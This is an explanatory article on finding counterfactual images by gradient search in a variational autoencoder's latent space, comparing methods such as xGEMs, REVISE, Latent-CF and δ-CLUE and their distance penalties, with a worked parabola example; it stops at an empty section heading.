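# Counterfactual images by latent-space search: how a generative model is used to find the smallest edit that changes a classifier's decision, and when the search stops

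## What is a counterfactual image, and why look for it in a latent space?

A counterfactual image is a slightly altered version of an image that a classifier assigns to a different class from the original. For example, if someone closes the top of an open-topped handwritten 4 with a short stroke, most people would read it as a 9, and a digit classifier will probably do the same. If it does, the altered image is a counterfactual for the original, and comparing the two shows one feature on which the classifier's decision depends. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which an edit that reverses a tumour classification on an MRI scan can help a doctor tell whether the shape, size or texture of a region drove the classification. A common way to find such an edit is to compress the image into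 a short list of numbers with a generative model, then adjust those numbers until the decoded image changes class.

A classifier here is a function $f$, usually a neural network, that takes an array of pixel values and returns a probability for each class. The target class is the class the edited image should receive (9 in this example), and the target probability is the probability the classifier gives that class. For a clear 4, the target probability starts near zero. If 4 and 9 are the only classes, the label changes from 4 to 9 when the target probability passes 0.5.

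The idea of explaining a decision this way comes from work on automated decisions about people. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling a rejected loan applicant, for example, that they would have got the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. A counterfactual explanation like this one gives input values that would have changed the model's output, ideally values as close to the real ones as possible.

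In causal inference, a counterfactual describes what would have happened in the world if some cause had been different. Working this out requires a model of how causes produce effects, so that a change in a person's career also changes their income. Wachter and colleagues use no such model. They change some inputs, hold the rest fixed and read off the output. The result describes the classifier, which may not match how the world works. For example, the closed-top 4 is not evidence of what the writer would have written under other circumstances.

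### The 2017 objective

To find a counterfactual for an input $x$, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered input $x'$ that minimises a sum of two terms:

$$(f(x') - y')^2 + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

Here $f(x')$ is the model's output, $y'$ is the target output, and $d$ is a distance between the original and the altered input. The first term is the classification loss, which falls as the output approaches the target. The second is a similarity penalty, which grows as $x'$ moves away from $x$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss. The 2017 paper puts the weight on the classification loss instead and raises it until the output is close enough to the target. Dividing by that weight gives the form above, so raising the weight is equivalent to lowering $\lambda$ step by step.

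Neither term requires $x'$ to be something that could exist. In one experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three variables, including race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. With squared distance as the penalty, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by forcing race to 0 or 1 and keeping the solution nearer to the original input. That works for three variables whose legal values are known. But an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and each can hold a legal value while the image as a whole looks unlike anything a camera or pen would produce.

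### Why a search over pixels returns noise

Four years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had minimised almost the same sum for a different purpose. They looked for a change $r$ to an image $x$ that would minimise $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r, l)$, where $l$ is a chosen wrong label and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. With $x' = x + r$, this is again a classification loss plus a weighted distance. Their results were adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that the classifier's answer changes but what a person sees in them does not. A decade of attempted defences has not eliminated them, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from essentially this definition. Wachter and colleagues described the smallest class-changing perturbation as a counterfactual under another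 name, though researchers dispute whether the two differ in kind.

The changes can be very small. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, Szegedy and colleagues reduced one network's accuracy to zero with an average change of 0.065 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white). Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change, caused that network no errors. The direction of the change therefore matters more than its size, and gradient descent is very good at finding a direction that causes errors.

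Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why that direction looks like noise. Suppose the classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x$. Shift every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel moves by only $\epsilon$. On MNIST, where $n$ is 784, a shift of 0.01 per pixel moves the score as far as changing a single average pixel by 7.84, almost eight times the full range from black to white. A squared-distance penalty favors such spread-out changes, because the smallest edit by that measure that produces a given rise in score changes every pixel in proportion to its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that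 deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. In their simplest test, a linear model that classified 3s and 7s with 1.6% error reached 99% error after such a shift (with $\epsilon$ = 0.25), and the added pattern bore no visible relation to either digit.

Searching over pixels also works poorly for handwritten 4s and 9s. A person can turn a 4 into a 9 by closing its top, which changes perhaps ten of the image's 784 pixels. *Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier to separate the two digits and ran gradient descent on the pixels until the probability of the target digit reached 0.5. The search changed 96.9% of the pixels, most of them slightly, including pixels in the empty border. Keeping the pixel values within their normal range reduced this to 60.0%, and using the distance measure that Wachter and colleagues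 recommend, which discourages changes to pixels that rarely vary in the data, reduced it to 46.5%.

### The data manifold

The noisy results all fall outside the set of realistic images. That set is a tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays, so a grid filled with random values practically never shows a recognisable picture. Researchers call the set the data manifold, on the assumption that it is a thin, curved surface with few dimensions. Its dimension is the number of independent ways an image can vary and stay realistic. For a digit, these might include slant, stroke thickness and the size of a loop.

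*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. The estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a size where each image holds 150,528 values. The exact figures deserve little trust, because estimates vary widely with the method. For the digit 1 alone, seven of the eight estimators in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gave between 8 and 15, and the other gave 85. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a method based on a diffusion model and estimated 66 to 120 for the ten digit classes. Still, all these estimates are far below 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and that is enough to justify searching on the manifold.

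Real images probably lie on several disconnected pieces rather than a single surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) presents evidence that common image datasets have roughly one piece per class, and that the pieces differ in dimension. If so, a continuous path from the 4s to the 9s has to cross a gap that contains few or no real images.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether adversarial examples leave the manifold. They built a dataset of letters by applying known transformations to computer fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. They then looked for the point on it nearest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation ran nearly at right angles to the manifold. This suggests restricting the search to the manifold. For real images,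 the manifold has no known formula, but a generative model can learn an approximation.

### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image $x$ and returns a distribution over latent codes. A latent code $z$ is a short list of numbers, and the space of all codes is the latent space. The distribution is usually Gaussian, so the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate $j$ of the code. The decoder turns a code into an image $D(z)$. The model also has a prior $p(z)$, a fixed distribution that codes should follow overall, which is normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate.

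Training adjusts both networks to minimise, over many images, the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\left[-\log p(x|z)\right] + D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the image when it starts from the code $z$. The left-hand part is the reconstruction term. If the decoder treats each pixel as Gaussian with a fixed variance, it reduces to the squared difference $\|x - D(z)\|^2$, up to constants. The right-hand part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution departs from the prior. For Gaussians it has a closed form:

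$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

This term is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, and it grows as the means move away from 0 or the standard deviations shrink toward 0. The whole loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the image under the model. The later textbook *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that lowering this loss improves the generative model and the encoder together.

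Reconstruction alone would reward an encoder that gave each training image its own isolated point, with empty regions between the points that the decoder was never trained on. The KL term counters this by pushing the codes into one overlapping cloud around the origin. During training the decoder receives random draws from that cloud, so it learns to return something image-like across the whole region. Kingma and Welling trained a VAE on MNIST with codes of only two numbers. When they decoded a regular grid of these codes, the resulting digits shaded into one another.

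To use this for counterfactuals, we replace $x'$ in the objective with $D(z)$ and vary $z$ instead of the pixels. Every candidate is then an output of the decoder. A code of ten numbers can be changed in ten directions, compared with 784 for the image, and none of the ten is likely to brighten one corner pixel and leave everything else alone. In the 4-versus-9 test of Balasubramanian and colleagues, a latent search with a VAE changed 29.4% of the pixels, nearly all of them around the strokes. A plain autoencoder, which has no KL term, did about as well at 29.7%, so on this easy dataset the gain came almost entirely from the short code and the decoder, not the prior. They also tested a pixel search with five loss terms and an autoencoder to steer it. It changed only 15.5% of the pixels, but took more than five times as long and tended to leave stray marks near the border.

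### Why the images blur

Using a decoder makes the images less sharp. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models*, proved that under squared error the best output for a code is the average of all the images that share it. Suppose two 4s receive the same code but the crossbar of one sits a pixel higher. The output with the lowest expected error has two grey crossbars. Bredell, Flouris and colleagues (2023), in *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders*, give another cause. A short code cannot hold everything about an image, so what it keeps depends on the loss. In natural images, broad patches of light and dark account for far more of the squared error than edges and fine texture do, so fine detail is lost first.

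A more powerful decoder can produce sharper pictures. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes one such design, which predicts each pixel from the code and the pixels before it. But *Likelihood-Free Variational Autoencoders* (2025) points out that decoders that can model images this well often learn to ignore the code, and a search that moves the code would then have no effect on the picture.

Blur is one part of the reconstruction error, the difference between an image and what the VAE returns when it encodes the image and decodes it without changing the code. Some of the 29.4% of pixels above would therefore have changed even without the search. Someone who compares the original photograph with the final output sees the reconstruction error together with the changes made by the search, and may mistake a loss of detail for a reason behind the classifier's decision.

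### Three demands that can conflict

A good counterfactual image must be classified differently from the original, stay close to it and look realistic. Oueslati and colleagues call these properties validity, proximity and plausibility. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, add that a person should be able to act on the suggested change, which matters for a loan applicant, who cannot become younger, but less for a picture of a digit.

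Three images could serve as the counterfactual for the open-topped 4. The first is someone else's neat 9, copied from the training set. It has the right class and is realistic, but it shares neither the slant nor the stroke of the original, so it does not isolate what made the difference. The second is the same 4 with adversarial noise, which has the right class and is extremely close to the original, but a person still sees a 4. The third is the 4 with its top closed, which has the right class, looks realistic and stays close to the original. The 2017 objective with squared pixel distance nevertheless ranks it below the noisy 4. Closing the gap means turning about ten black pixels white, which gives a squared distance of 10. Noise at the average level that Szegedy and colleagues needed gives 784 × 0.065², or about 3.3. No choice of $\lambda$ reverses the order, since both images can reach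 the same target probability and only the distance separates them. Searching in the latent space avoids this problem by excluding the noisy 4, provided that no latent code decodes to it.

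## How does the search work, step by step?

The search uses a trained classifier and a trained VAE, and it leaves the weights of both unchanged. It uses gradient descent to adjust only the latent code of a single image, which is perhaps ten or a hundred numbers. Training a network uses the same procedure to adjust a very large number of weights over many images.

In the pseudocode below, $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder, $f_t$ the target probability, $\ell$ the classification loss, $d$ a distance between images and $\eta$ the step size.

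```
input: image x, target class t, penalty weight λ, step size η

z  ← E(x)                            encode the input
x' ← D(z)                            decode the code
p  ← f_t(x')                         classify the decoded image
while the stopping rule is not met:
    L  ← ℓ(p) + λ · d(x, x')         compute the loss
    g  ← gradient of L with respect to z
    z  ← z − η · g                   move the code
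    x' ← D(z)                        decode again
    p  ← f_t(x')                     classify again
return x'
```

For the open-topped 4, the first decoded image is a slightly blurred 4 with a target probability near zero, so the loss is high. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the code would lower the loss fastest. After one step in that direction, the decoder produces a new image of the digit, a little more closed at the top, and the cycle repeats.

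The search first tests the VAE's reconstruction of the input, $D(E(x))$, rather than the input $x$ itself. If reconstruction error pushes that image over the decision boundary, the search stops before taking a step and returns a blurred copy of the input as the "counterfactual". Comparing the classifier's output on $x$ and $D(E(x))$ before the search starts will catch this.

### The gradient with respect to the code

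The loss depends on the code only through the decoded image, so the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_z L = J(z)^\top \left[\,\ell'(p)\,\nabla_{x'} f_t(x') + \lambda\,\nabla_{x'} d(x, x')\,\right]$$

$J(z)$ is the decoder's Jacobian, a table of partial derivatives with one row per pixel and one column per code number. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which pixel $i$ brightens as code number $j$ increases. For an MNIST digit and a ten-number code, the table has 784 rows and 10 columns.

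The square bracket holds the gradient that a pixel search would follow, including its noisy pattern. Multiplying by $J^\top$ reduces its 784 numbers to ten, one for each code number. To get each of the ten, the gradient at every pixel is multiplied by the code number's effect on that pixel, and the products are added up. If one code number controls the gap at the top of the 4, and the classifier's output depends on the pixels in that gap, the products share a sign and add up to a large number. A pixel gradient that flips sign from one pixel to the next mostly cancels in the sum, because a typical decoder changes neighbouring pixels together.

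A small step in the code therefore changes the image by about

$$\Delta x' \approx -\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_{x'} L$$

The matrix $JJ^\top$ removes any part of the pixel gradient that the decoder cannot produce from the current code, and it enlarges the parts to which the decoder is most sensitive. In *Diffeomorphic Optimization*, Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues (2026) prove that for smooth, invertible generative models, a gradient step on the code is also a gradient step along the surface of decoded outputs, up to an error proportional to $\eta^2$. Lengths on that surface are measured by distances in the code. They use this result to redesign proteins with diffusion and flow models. A VAE's decoder meets the invertibility condition only if different codes always give different images. Its surface is the set of images it can produce, which matches the data manifold only as well as the VAE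 has learned it. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) warn that ordinary steps can move the code into regions without training data, where the decoder must extrapolate.

In practice, software computes the gradient by backpropagation, working backwards through the classifier's layers to the image and then through the decoder's layers to the code, without building the full Jacobian. Going through the decoder takes time at every step. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, avoided this by training a classifier directly on latent codes, which made the gradient up to ten times faster to compute. But the resulting edits explain that new classifier, so the method doesn't help someone who wants to inspect an existing one.

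### A worked example on a parabola

*xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of search with a drawing in which every realistic data point lies on a parabola and a straight line separates two classes. Adding numbers to such a drawing makes each step easy to check by hand.

Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the code is a single number, $z$. The decoder is $g(z) = (z, z^2)$, so the realistic images are the points on the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$. The classifier computes a score $s = 2x_1 + x_2 - 3$ and converts it to a target probability with the logistic function, $p = \sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The input is the image $(0, 0)$, whose code is $z = 0$. Its score is −3, so its target probability is 0.047.

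Take $\ell(p) = -\log p$ as the loss, with no similarity penalty. The score's gradient with respect to the pixels is $(2, 1)$ everywhere, and the decoder's Jacobian is $(1, 2z)$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = -(1-p)\,(2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2z) = -(1-p)(2 + 2z)$$

At $z = 0$ this is −1.91. With a step size of 0.1 the code moves to 0.19, and the search continues as follows.

| Step | Code | Image | Target probability | Gradient |
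|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.047 | −1.91 |
| 1 | 0.19 | (0.19, 0.04) | 0.070 | −2.21 |
| 2 | 0.41 | (0.41, 0.17) | 0.119 | −2.49 |
| 3 | 0.66 | (0.66, 0.44) | 0.224 | −2.58 |
| 4 | 0.92 | (0.92, 0.84) | 0.421 | −2.22 |
| 5 | 1.14 | (1.14, 1.30) | 0.642 | −1.53 |

The decision boundary, where $p = 0.5$, meets the curve at $z = 1$. The image there is $(1, 1)$, at distance 1.41 from the input. The fifth step crosses the boundary and ends at distance 1.73. With a step size of 0.2, the search takes only three steps but ends at $z = 1.34$, at distance 2.23.

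A search over pixels isn't restricted to the curve. Its gradient always points along $(2, 1)$, so it moves in a straight line to $(1.2, 0.6)$, the nearest boundary point in the plane. The distance is 1.34, which is less than 1.41, so this point is the better answer under the 2017 objective. But a realistic image whose first pixel is 1.2 has a second pixel of 1.44, so $(1.2, 0.6)$, like the noisy 4, is an image that never occurs.

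The search can also end at a boundary point that isn't the closest one in image space. In the same example, the boundary meets the parabola a second time, at $z = -3$. A search that starts from the image $(-2, 4)$, whose target probability is also 0.047, moves left because the factor $2 + 2z$ is now negative. It ends near $(-3, 9)$, at distance 5.10 from its input, although the boundary point $(1, 1)$ is only 4.24 away. In latent space, $(-3, 9)$ is the closer point, with a code at distance 1 from the starting code, compared with 3 for $(1, 1)$. At $z = -1$, between the two basins, the gradient is zero, so a search that starts there never moves.

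Real classifiers produce similar obstacles. When Theobald and colleagues followed a straight line between the codes of two MNIST digits, the target probability from a classifier trained on images rose and fell several times. One of their searches, from a 3 to an 8 with an ensemble of classifiers, spent more than 200 steps near a local maximum and then returned an unrealistic image.

### Weak gradients and the optimiser

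The choice of loss affects how strongly the search moves at the start. If the classifier ends in a logistic function and gives the target class probability $p$, the loss $-\log p$ has a gradient proportional to $1 - p$, which is near its maximum when $p$ is tiny. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, instead maximize $p$ itself, whose gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$. In the parabola example, the two factors start at 0.95 and 0.045, a ratio of 21. If $p$ starts at 0.0001, the ratio is 10,000 and plain gradient ascent on $p$ hardly moves. A squared error between $p$ and a target value has the same weakness, because its gradient also contains the factor $p(1-p)$.

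Such small probabilities are common. Theobald and colleagues found that an image classifier's target probability stays close to 0 over a long stretch of the latent path, then rises almost to 1 within a short one. *LeapFactual* (2025), which proposes a different kind of generative model for the task, lists vanishing gradients in the classifier or the generator among the main weaknesses of optimisation-based search.

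Most implementations use the Adam optimiser, which largely removes this problem. For each coordinate of the latent code, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. This cancels the overall size of the gradient, so on the first step every coordinate moves by about the step size, whether its gradient was large or tiny. The step size is therefore easy to interpret, but a coordinate with almost no effect on the class initially moves as far as one that matters.

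Published step sizes vary a lot. Goldwasser and Hooker started Adam at 0.01 for face images, using the latent space of StyleGAN3, a different type of generator. The documentation of JuliaTrustworthyAI, an open-source software project, uses 0.5 to turn an MNIST 8 into a 3 with a VAE. If the code has ten numbers, a first step of 0.5 in each moves it by 1.6, about half the typical distance between a code and the origin. Steps that long can carry the search well past the boundary before the class is checked.

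### Where the search starts

The encoder returns a distribution over codes, and the search has to start from one of them. It usually starts from the mean, which is the same on every run. Theobald and colleagues instead draw a random sample from the distribution. If each of ten coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.3, a sample lies about 0.9 from the mean, which noticeably changes the digit before the search begins. But repeated runs may then find different counterfactuals for the same input, and these can point to different reasons for one decision. Some VAEs also have a random decoder, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel. In that case, Pegios and colleagues classify the mean image so that the loss does not fluctuate between evaluations.

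More recent methods may start the search somewhere other than the input's own code. *GenFacts* (2025) works on time series, with a frozen encoder, decoder and classifier. At first, it started from the input's code and used an extra loss term to pull the search towards the target class. Starting instead from the average code of several members of the target class gave a higher success rate and faster convergence, and made the extra term unnecessary. This starting point is probably already in the target class, so the similarity penalty has to bring the result back towards the input.

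Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, optimise a chain of codes that runs from the input to an example of the target class. They argue that repeated steps from a single start use only local information and often end at an on-manifold adversarial example, an image that the decoder can produce but that a person would not recognise as the target class. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the frozen VAE but adds some noise to the input's code, then uses a flow model to turn the noisy code into a clean one step by step. At each step it decodes an estimate of the final image and uses the classifier's response to guide the search.

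### What the search needs from the classifier

The search in *xGEMs* must be able to differentiate the classifier's output with respect to its input, because the chain rule contains $\nabla_{x'} f_t(x')$, even though Joshi and colleagues describe the classifier as a black box. A predicted label is not enough, since it is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Decision trees have the same problem. A classifier behind a web service may return probabilities but no gradients.

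If the classifier returns probabilities, finite differences can replace the gradient. The program nudges each number in the code up and then down, decodes both versions and compares their probabilities for the target class. A ten-number code needs 20 classifier queries per step, compared with 1,568 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggested genetic or Bayesian optimisation when the gradient is unavailable, but left measuring the loss in quality to later work.

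*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) removes the search altogether. It trains a linear probe, a weighted sum $w^\top z$ of the latent code, to imitate the classifier. For a latent direction $v$ that corresponds to one visual feature, it then computes the edit in one go:

$$\delta = -\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v}\,v$$

Adding $\delta$ to the code changes $w^\top z$ to $-w^\top z$, which moves the code to the same distance on the other side of the probe's boundary. Adding half of $\delta$ would put the code on the boundary. The full edit flips the probe's decision, but it changes the original classifier's decision only if the probe approximates that classifier well at that point.

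### Three early versions

*xGEMs* (2018), REVISE (2019) and Latent-CF (2020) all run the loop above but differ in what they minimise. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) covers both pixel and latent searches with one objective, a classification loss plus a weighted penalty, both computed on $g(z)$. If $g$ leaves its input unchanged, the search changes pixels, as in the 2017 method. With a VAE decoder as $g$, the search becomes REVISE.

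The objective in *xGEMs* is

$$d(x, D(z)) + \lambda_{c}\,\ell(f(D(z)), t)$$

with the weight on the classification loss, as in the 2017 paper. The penalty weight is therefore $\lambda = 1/\lambda_c$. Joshi and colleagues presented the method as a diagnostic tool for people who build classifiers, and they kept the intermediate images as well as the last one. In one MNIST run with a 100-number code, they asked for a 5 to become a 7. The classifier's label went from 5 to 8 and only then to 7, although the images in between already looked like 7s to a person. The final image alone would have hidden this.

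The update printed in the paper's algorithm adds the gradient to the latent code, but the definition is a minimisation, so the gradient should be subtracted. On the parabola, adding it would move the code from 0 to −0.19 and lower the target probability from 0.047 to 0.034. The code would then drift towards the dead point at $z = -1$. The plus sign in Goldwasser and Hooker's pseudocode is correct, because they maximise a probability.

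Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced REVISE for people whom an automated system had refused credit. They began with a constrained problem, which was to find the closest profile $x'$ that the classifier accepts, among all profiles with a probability density above some level $\gamma$. Nobody can evaluate that density exactly, so they replaced the constraint with a decoder and minimised

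$$\ell(f(D(z)), t) + \lambda\, d(x, D(z))$$

This is the *xGEMs* objective with the weight on the other term. $\lambda$ was chosen by cross-validation, and the search stopped when the label changed. The formula no longer includes the level $\gamma$, so only the decoder keeps the search from reaching an improbable profile.

REVISE can produce an impossible record, as one of the credit examples shows. A client's largest bill over six months was 2,240 and the most recent was 2,050. For a neural network classifier, REVISE changed these to about 1,549 and about 2,060. The most recent bill is one of the six months' bills, so it can't be higher than the largest. Joshi and colleagues pointed out this contradiction. The competing method in their test, which handles only linear classifiers, changed fewer entries but by larger amounts. For the same client, it raised the latest payment from 80 to 6,010.

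REVISE also works on images, and was used on faces to look for bias in hair-colour classifiers. Both the 2018 and the 2019 paper report a weight of 0.01 for their experiments on faces. Taken literally, that is a penalty weight of 100 in the 2018 paper and 0.01 in the 2019 paper, a factor of 10,000. Zaher and colleagues add to the confusion by writing the REVISE objective with the weight on the classification loss. A value of $\lambda$ copied from one paper into another's code can therefore have the opposite of the intended effect.

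Latent-CF drops the similarity penalty. Balasubramanian and colleagues minimise only

$$\ell(f(D(z)), p^*)$$

where $p^*$ is a chosen target probability, such as 0.5, and the loss measures how far the classifier's output is from it. Nothing in this objective refers to the original image. The edit stays small, if it does, because the search starts at the input's code and ends soon after it reaches $p^*$. They chose such a bare method on purpose, as a baseline that would show how much the latent space contributes by itself. Goldwasser and Hooker's method has no penalty either. With a 64-number VAE code it turned an MNIST 4 into a 9 by curling and extending the left prong.

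### How Latent-CF compared with pixel searches

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared Latent-CF with the plain pixel search, the two refinements of that search, and Prototype-CF, which uses five loss terms. They tested the methods on MNIST 4s and 9s with a target probability of 0.5. One of Prototype-CF's loss terms pulls the image's code towards the average code of nearby target-class examples. The paper has two versions, which report different numbers. The scores and times in the table come from the first version, and the shares of changed pixels come from both.

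| Method | In-distribution score | Pixels changed, first version | Pixels changed, second version | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 0.098 | 77.5% | 96.9% | 0.35 |
| Pixel search with clipping | 0.111 | 48.7% | 60.0% | 0.40 |
| Pixel search with Wachter distance | 0.117 | 38.4% | 46.5% | 0.36 |
| Prototype-CF | 0.133 | 16.8% | 15.5% | 15.40 |
| Latent-CF, plain autoencoder | 0.135 | 24.2% | 29.7% | 1.13 |
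| Latent-CF, VAE | – | – | 29.4% | – |

The methods rank in the same order in both versions, which is somewhat reassuring given how much the percentages changed. A similarity penalty cannot explain the large gap between the plain pixel search and Latent-CF, because neither uses one. Latent-CF took about three times as long as the plain pixel search because every step also passes through the decoder.

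Prototype-CF took almost fourteen times as long as Latent-CF in the first version. Much of that gap may come from automatic differentiation rather than the latent space. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that Latent-CF benefits from automatic differentiation, while Prototype-CF treats the classifier as a black box and cannot use it. A fair comparison of speed would give both methods the same access to the classifier.

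On tabular loan data from the company Lending Club, as on MNIST, the VAE brought "little to no benefit" over a plain autoencoder on summary measures, but the two models led to different suggested changes for the same applicants. The changes raised the applicant's credit score by an average of 13% with the plain autoencoder and 14% with the VAE. Another loan variable, however, fell by 26% with the plain autoencoder and rose by 16% with the VAE.

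The in-distribution score also needs to be interpreted with care. For each of the 784 pixels, Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated how often each brightness occurs among images of the target class, using kernel density estimation, which smooths a histogram into a curve. To score an image, they took the estimated density at each pixel's brightness and averaged these values over all pixels. The original images scored 0.137, so Latent-CF's 0.135 looks almost perfect.

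But the score treats every pixel separately, so it doesn't measure whether neighbouring pixels form a stroke or whether the strokes form a 9. An image made by copying each pixel from a different, randomly chosen 9 would score as well on average as real 9s, because each pixel's brightness comes from the right distribution, but it would look like scattered specks. The score does fall when an image has grey in places where 9s are always black. The plain pixel search leaves a lot of this grey around the border, which probably accounts for most of its low score. A decoder trained only to produce digits on a black background will avoid this grey even when the shape it produces isn't a digit.

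## What keeps the edited image close to the original?

Most latent searches keep the edit small by adding a term to the classification loss that penalizes differences between the original and edited images. This term can measure the difference in pixels, in latent codes, or in the features that another network computes from the images. Some methods also set a hard limit on how far the code may move.

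### Distance between images

The two most common penalties add up the pixel changes, with or without squaring them first:

$$\|x-x'\|_1 = \sum_i |x_i - x'_i| \qquad\qquad \|x-x'\|_2^2 = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The first is the L1 distance and the second is the squared L2 distance. Squaring makes small changes add very little to the distance. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01 gives an L1 distance of 7.84, and so does changing ten pixels by 0.784. The squared L2 distance is 0.08 when all the pixels change and 6.1 when only ten do.

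Switching to L1 reverses the ranking of the two edits to the open-topped 4. The penalty for closing the top is still 10, but the penalty for adding noise rises from 3.3 to 51. A person would also consider closing the top the smaller edit, although a pixel search could still find a change to a few scattered pixels with a lower penalty than the stroke.

The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend is a weighted L1:

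$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of pixel $k$, the typical distance between its value and its median over the dataset. Pixels that rarely vary have a small MAD, so changing them adds a large penalty. On MNIST, any pixel that is black in more than half of the images has a MAD of zero, so the software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Prototype-CF, the five-term method in the comparison by Balasubramanian and colleagues, uses a weighted sum of L1 and squared L2.

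In a pixel search, an L1 penalty can keep a pixel exactly at its original value. A latent search mostly loses this benefit because each number in the latent code affects many pixels. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) warns that searching a latent space does not guarantee that only a few inputs change.

### Distance between codes

A penalty can instead measure how far the code has moved from its starting point, $\|z - z_0\|$, where $z_0 = E(x)$. This takes little compute, but equal distances in the code can correspond to very different changes in the image. On the parabola from the previous section, moving the code by 0.1 moves the image by about 0.1 near $z = 0$ and by about 0.6 near $z = 3$. Curved latent distances are meant to correct for this.

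An L1 penalty on the code favours edits that change only a few code numbers. Such an edit is easier to interpret if each number controls one recognisable feature, such as slant, but ordinary VAE training doesn't particularly encourage this.

### A hard limit on the code

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for an edit that makes a classifier more certain, without specifying a target class. Their method, CLUE, minimises the entropy $H$ of the predicted class probabilities plus $\lambda$ times the L1 distance from the original image. Entropy is high when several classes seem likely, so lowering it might turn an ambiguous digit into a clear 7 or a clear 9.

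Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, added a limit on how far the code can move:

$$\min_z\; H(D(z)) + \lambda\, d(x, D(z)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - z_0\|_2 \le \delta$$

The search takes an ordinary gradient step. If the new code lies outside the ball of radius $\delta$, the search moves it back to the nearest point on the surface:

$$z \leftarrow z_0 + \delta\,\frac{z - z_0}{\|z - z_0\|_2}$$

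The pseudocode in this paper and in its longer successor, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), omits the first $z_0$. Followed literally, it would place the latent code on a ball around the origin, which may be far from the input.

Ley and colleagues tested radii from 0.5 to 3.5 on the eight MNIST test digits their classifier was least certain about, starting searches from many random points inside the ball. Larger radii gave images that the classifier was more certain about but that were further from the original. At small radii, nearly all the solutions lay on the surface of the ball, so the radius determined the size of the edit. Adding an image penalty with $\lambda = 0.03$ reduced the distance considerably and raised the uncertainty only a little.

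A hard limit guarantees that the code stays nearby, but the ball may contain no image of the target class. On the parabola, a search that starts at $z = 0$ with $\delta = 0.9$ can't raise the target probability above 0.40. It needs a radius of 1 to reach the boundary and 1.49 to reach a probability of 0.9.

The right radius also depends on the VAE. When Ley and colleagues used longer codes, more solutions ended up on the surface of a ball of the same radius. They suggest choosing $\delta$ based on the latent distance from the input to its nearest training examples in each class.

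### Distance in a network's features

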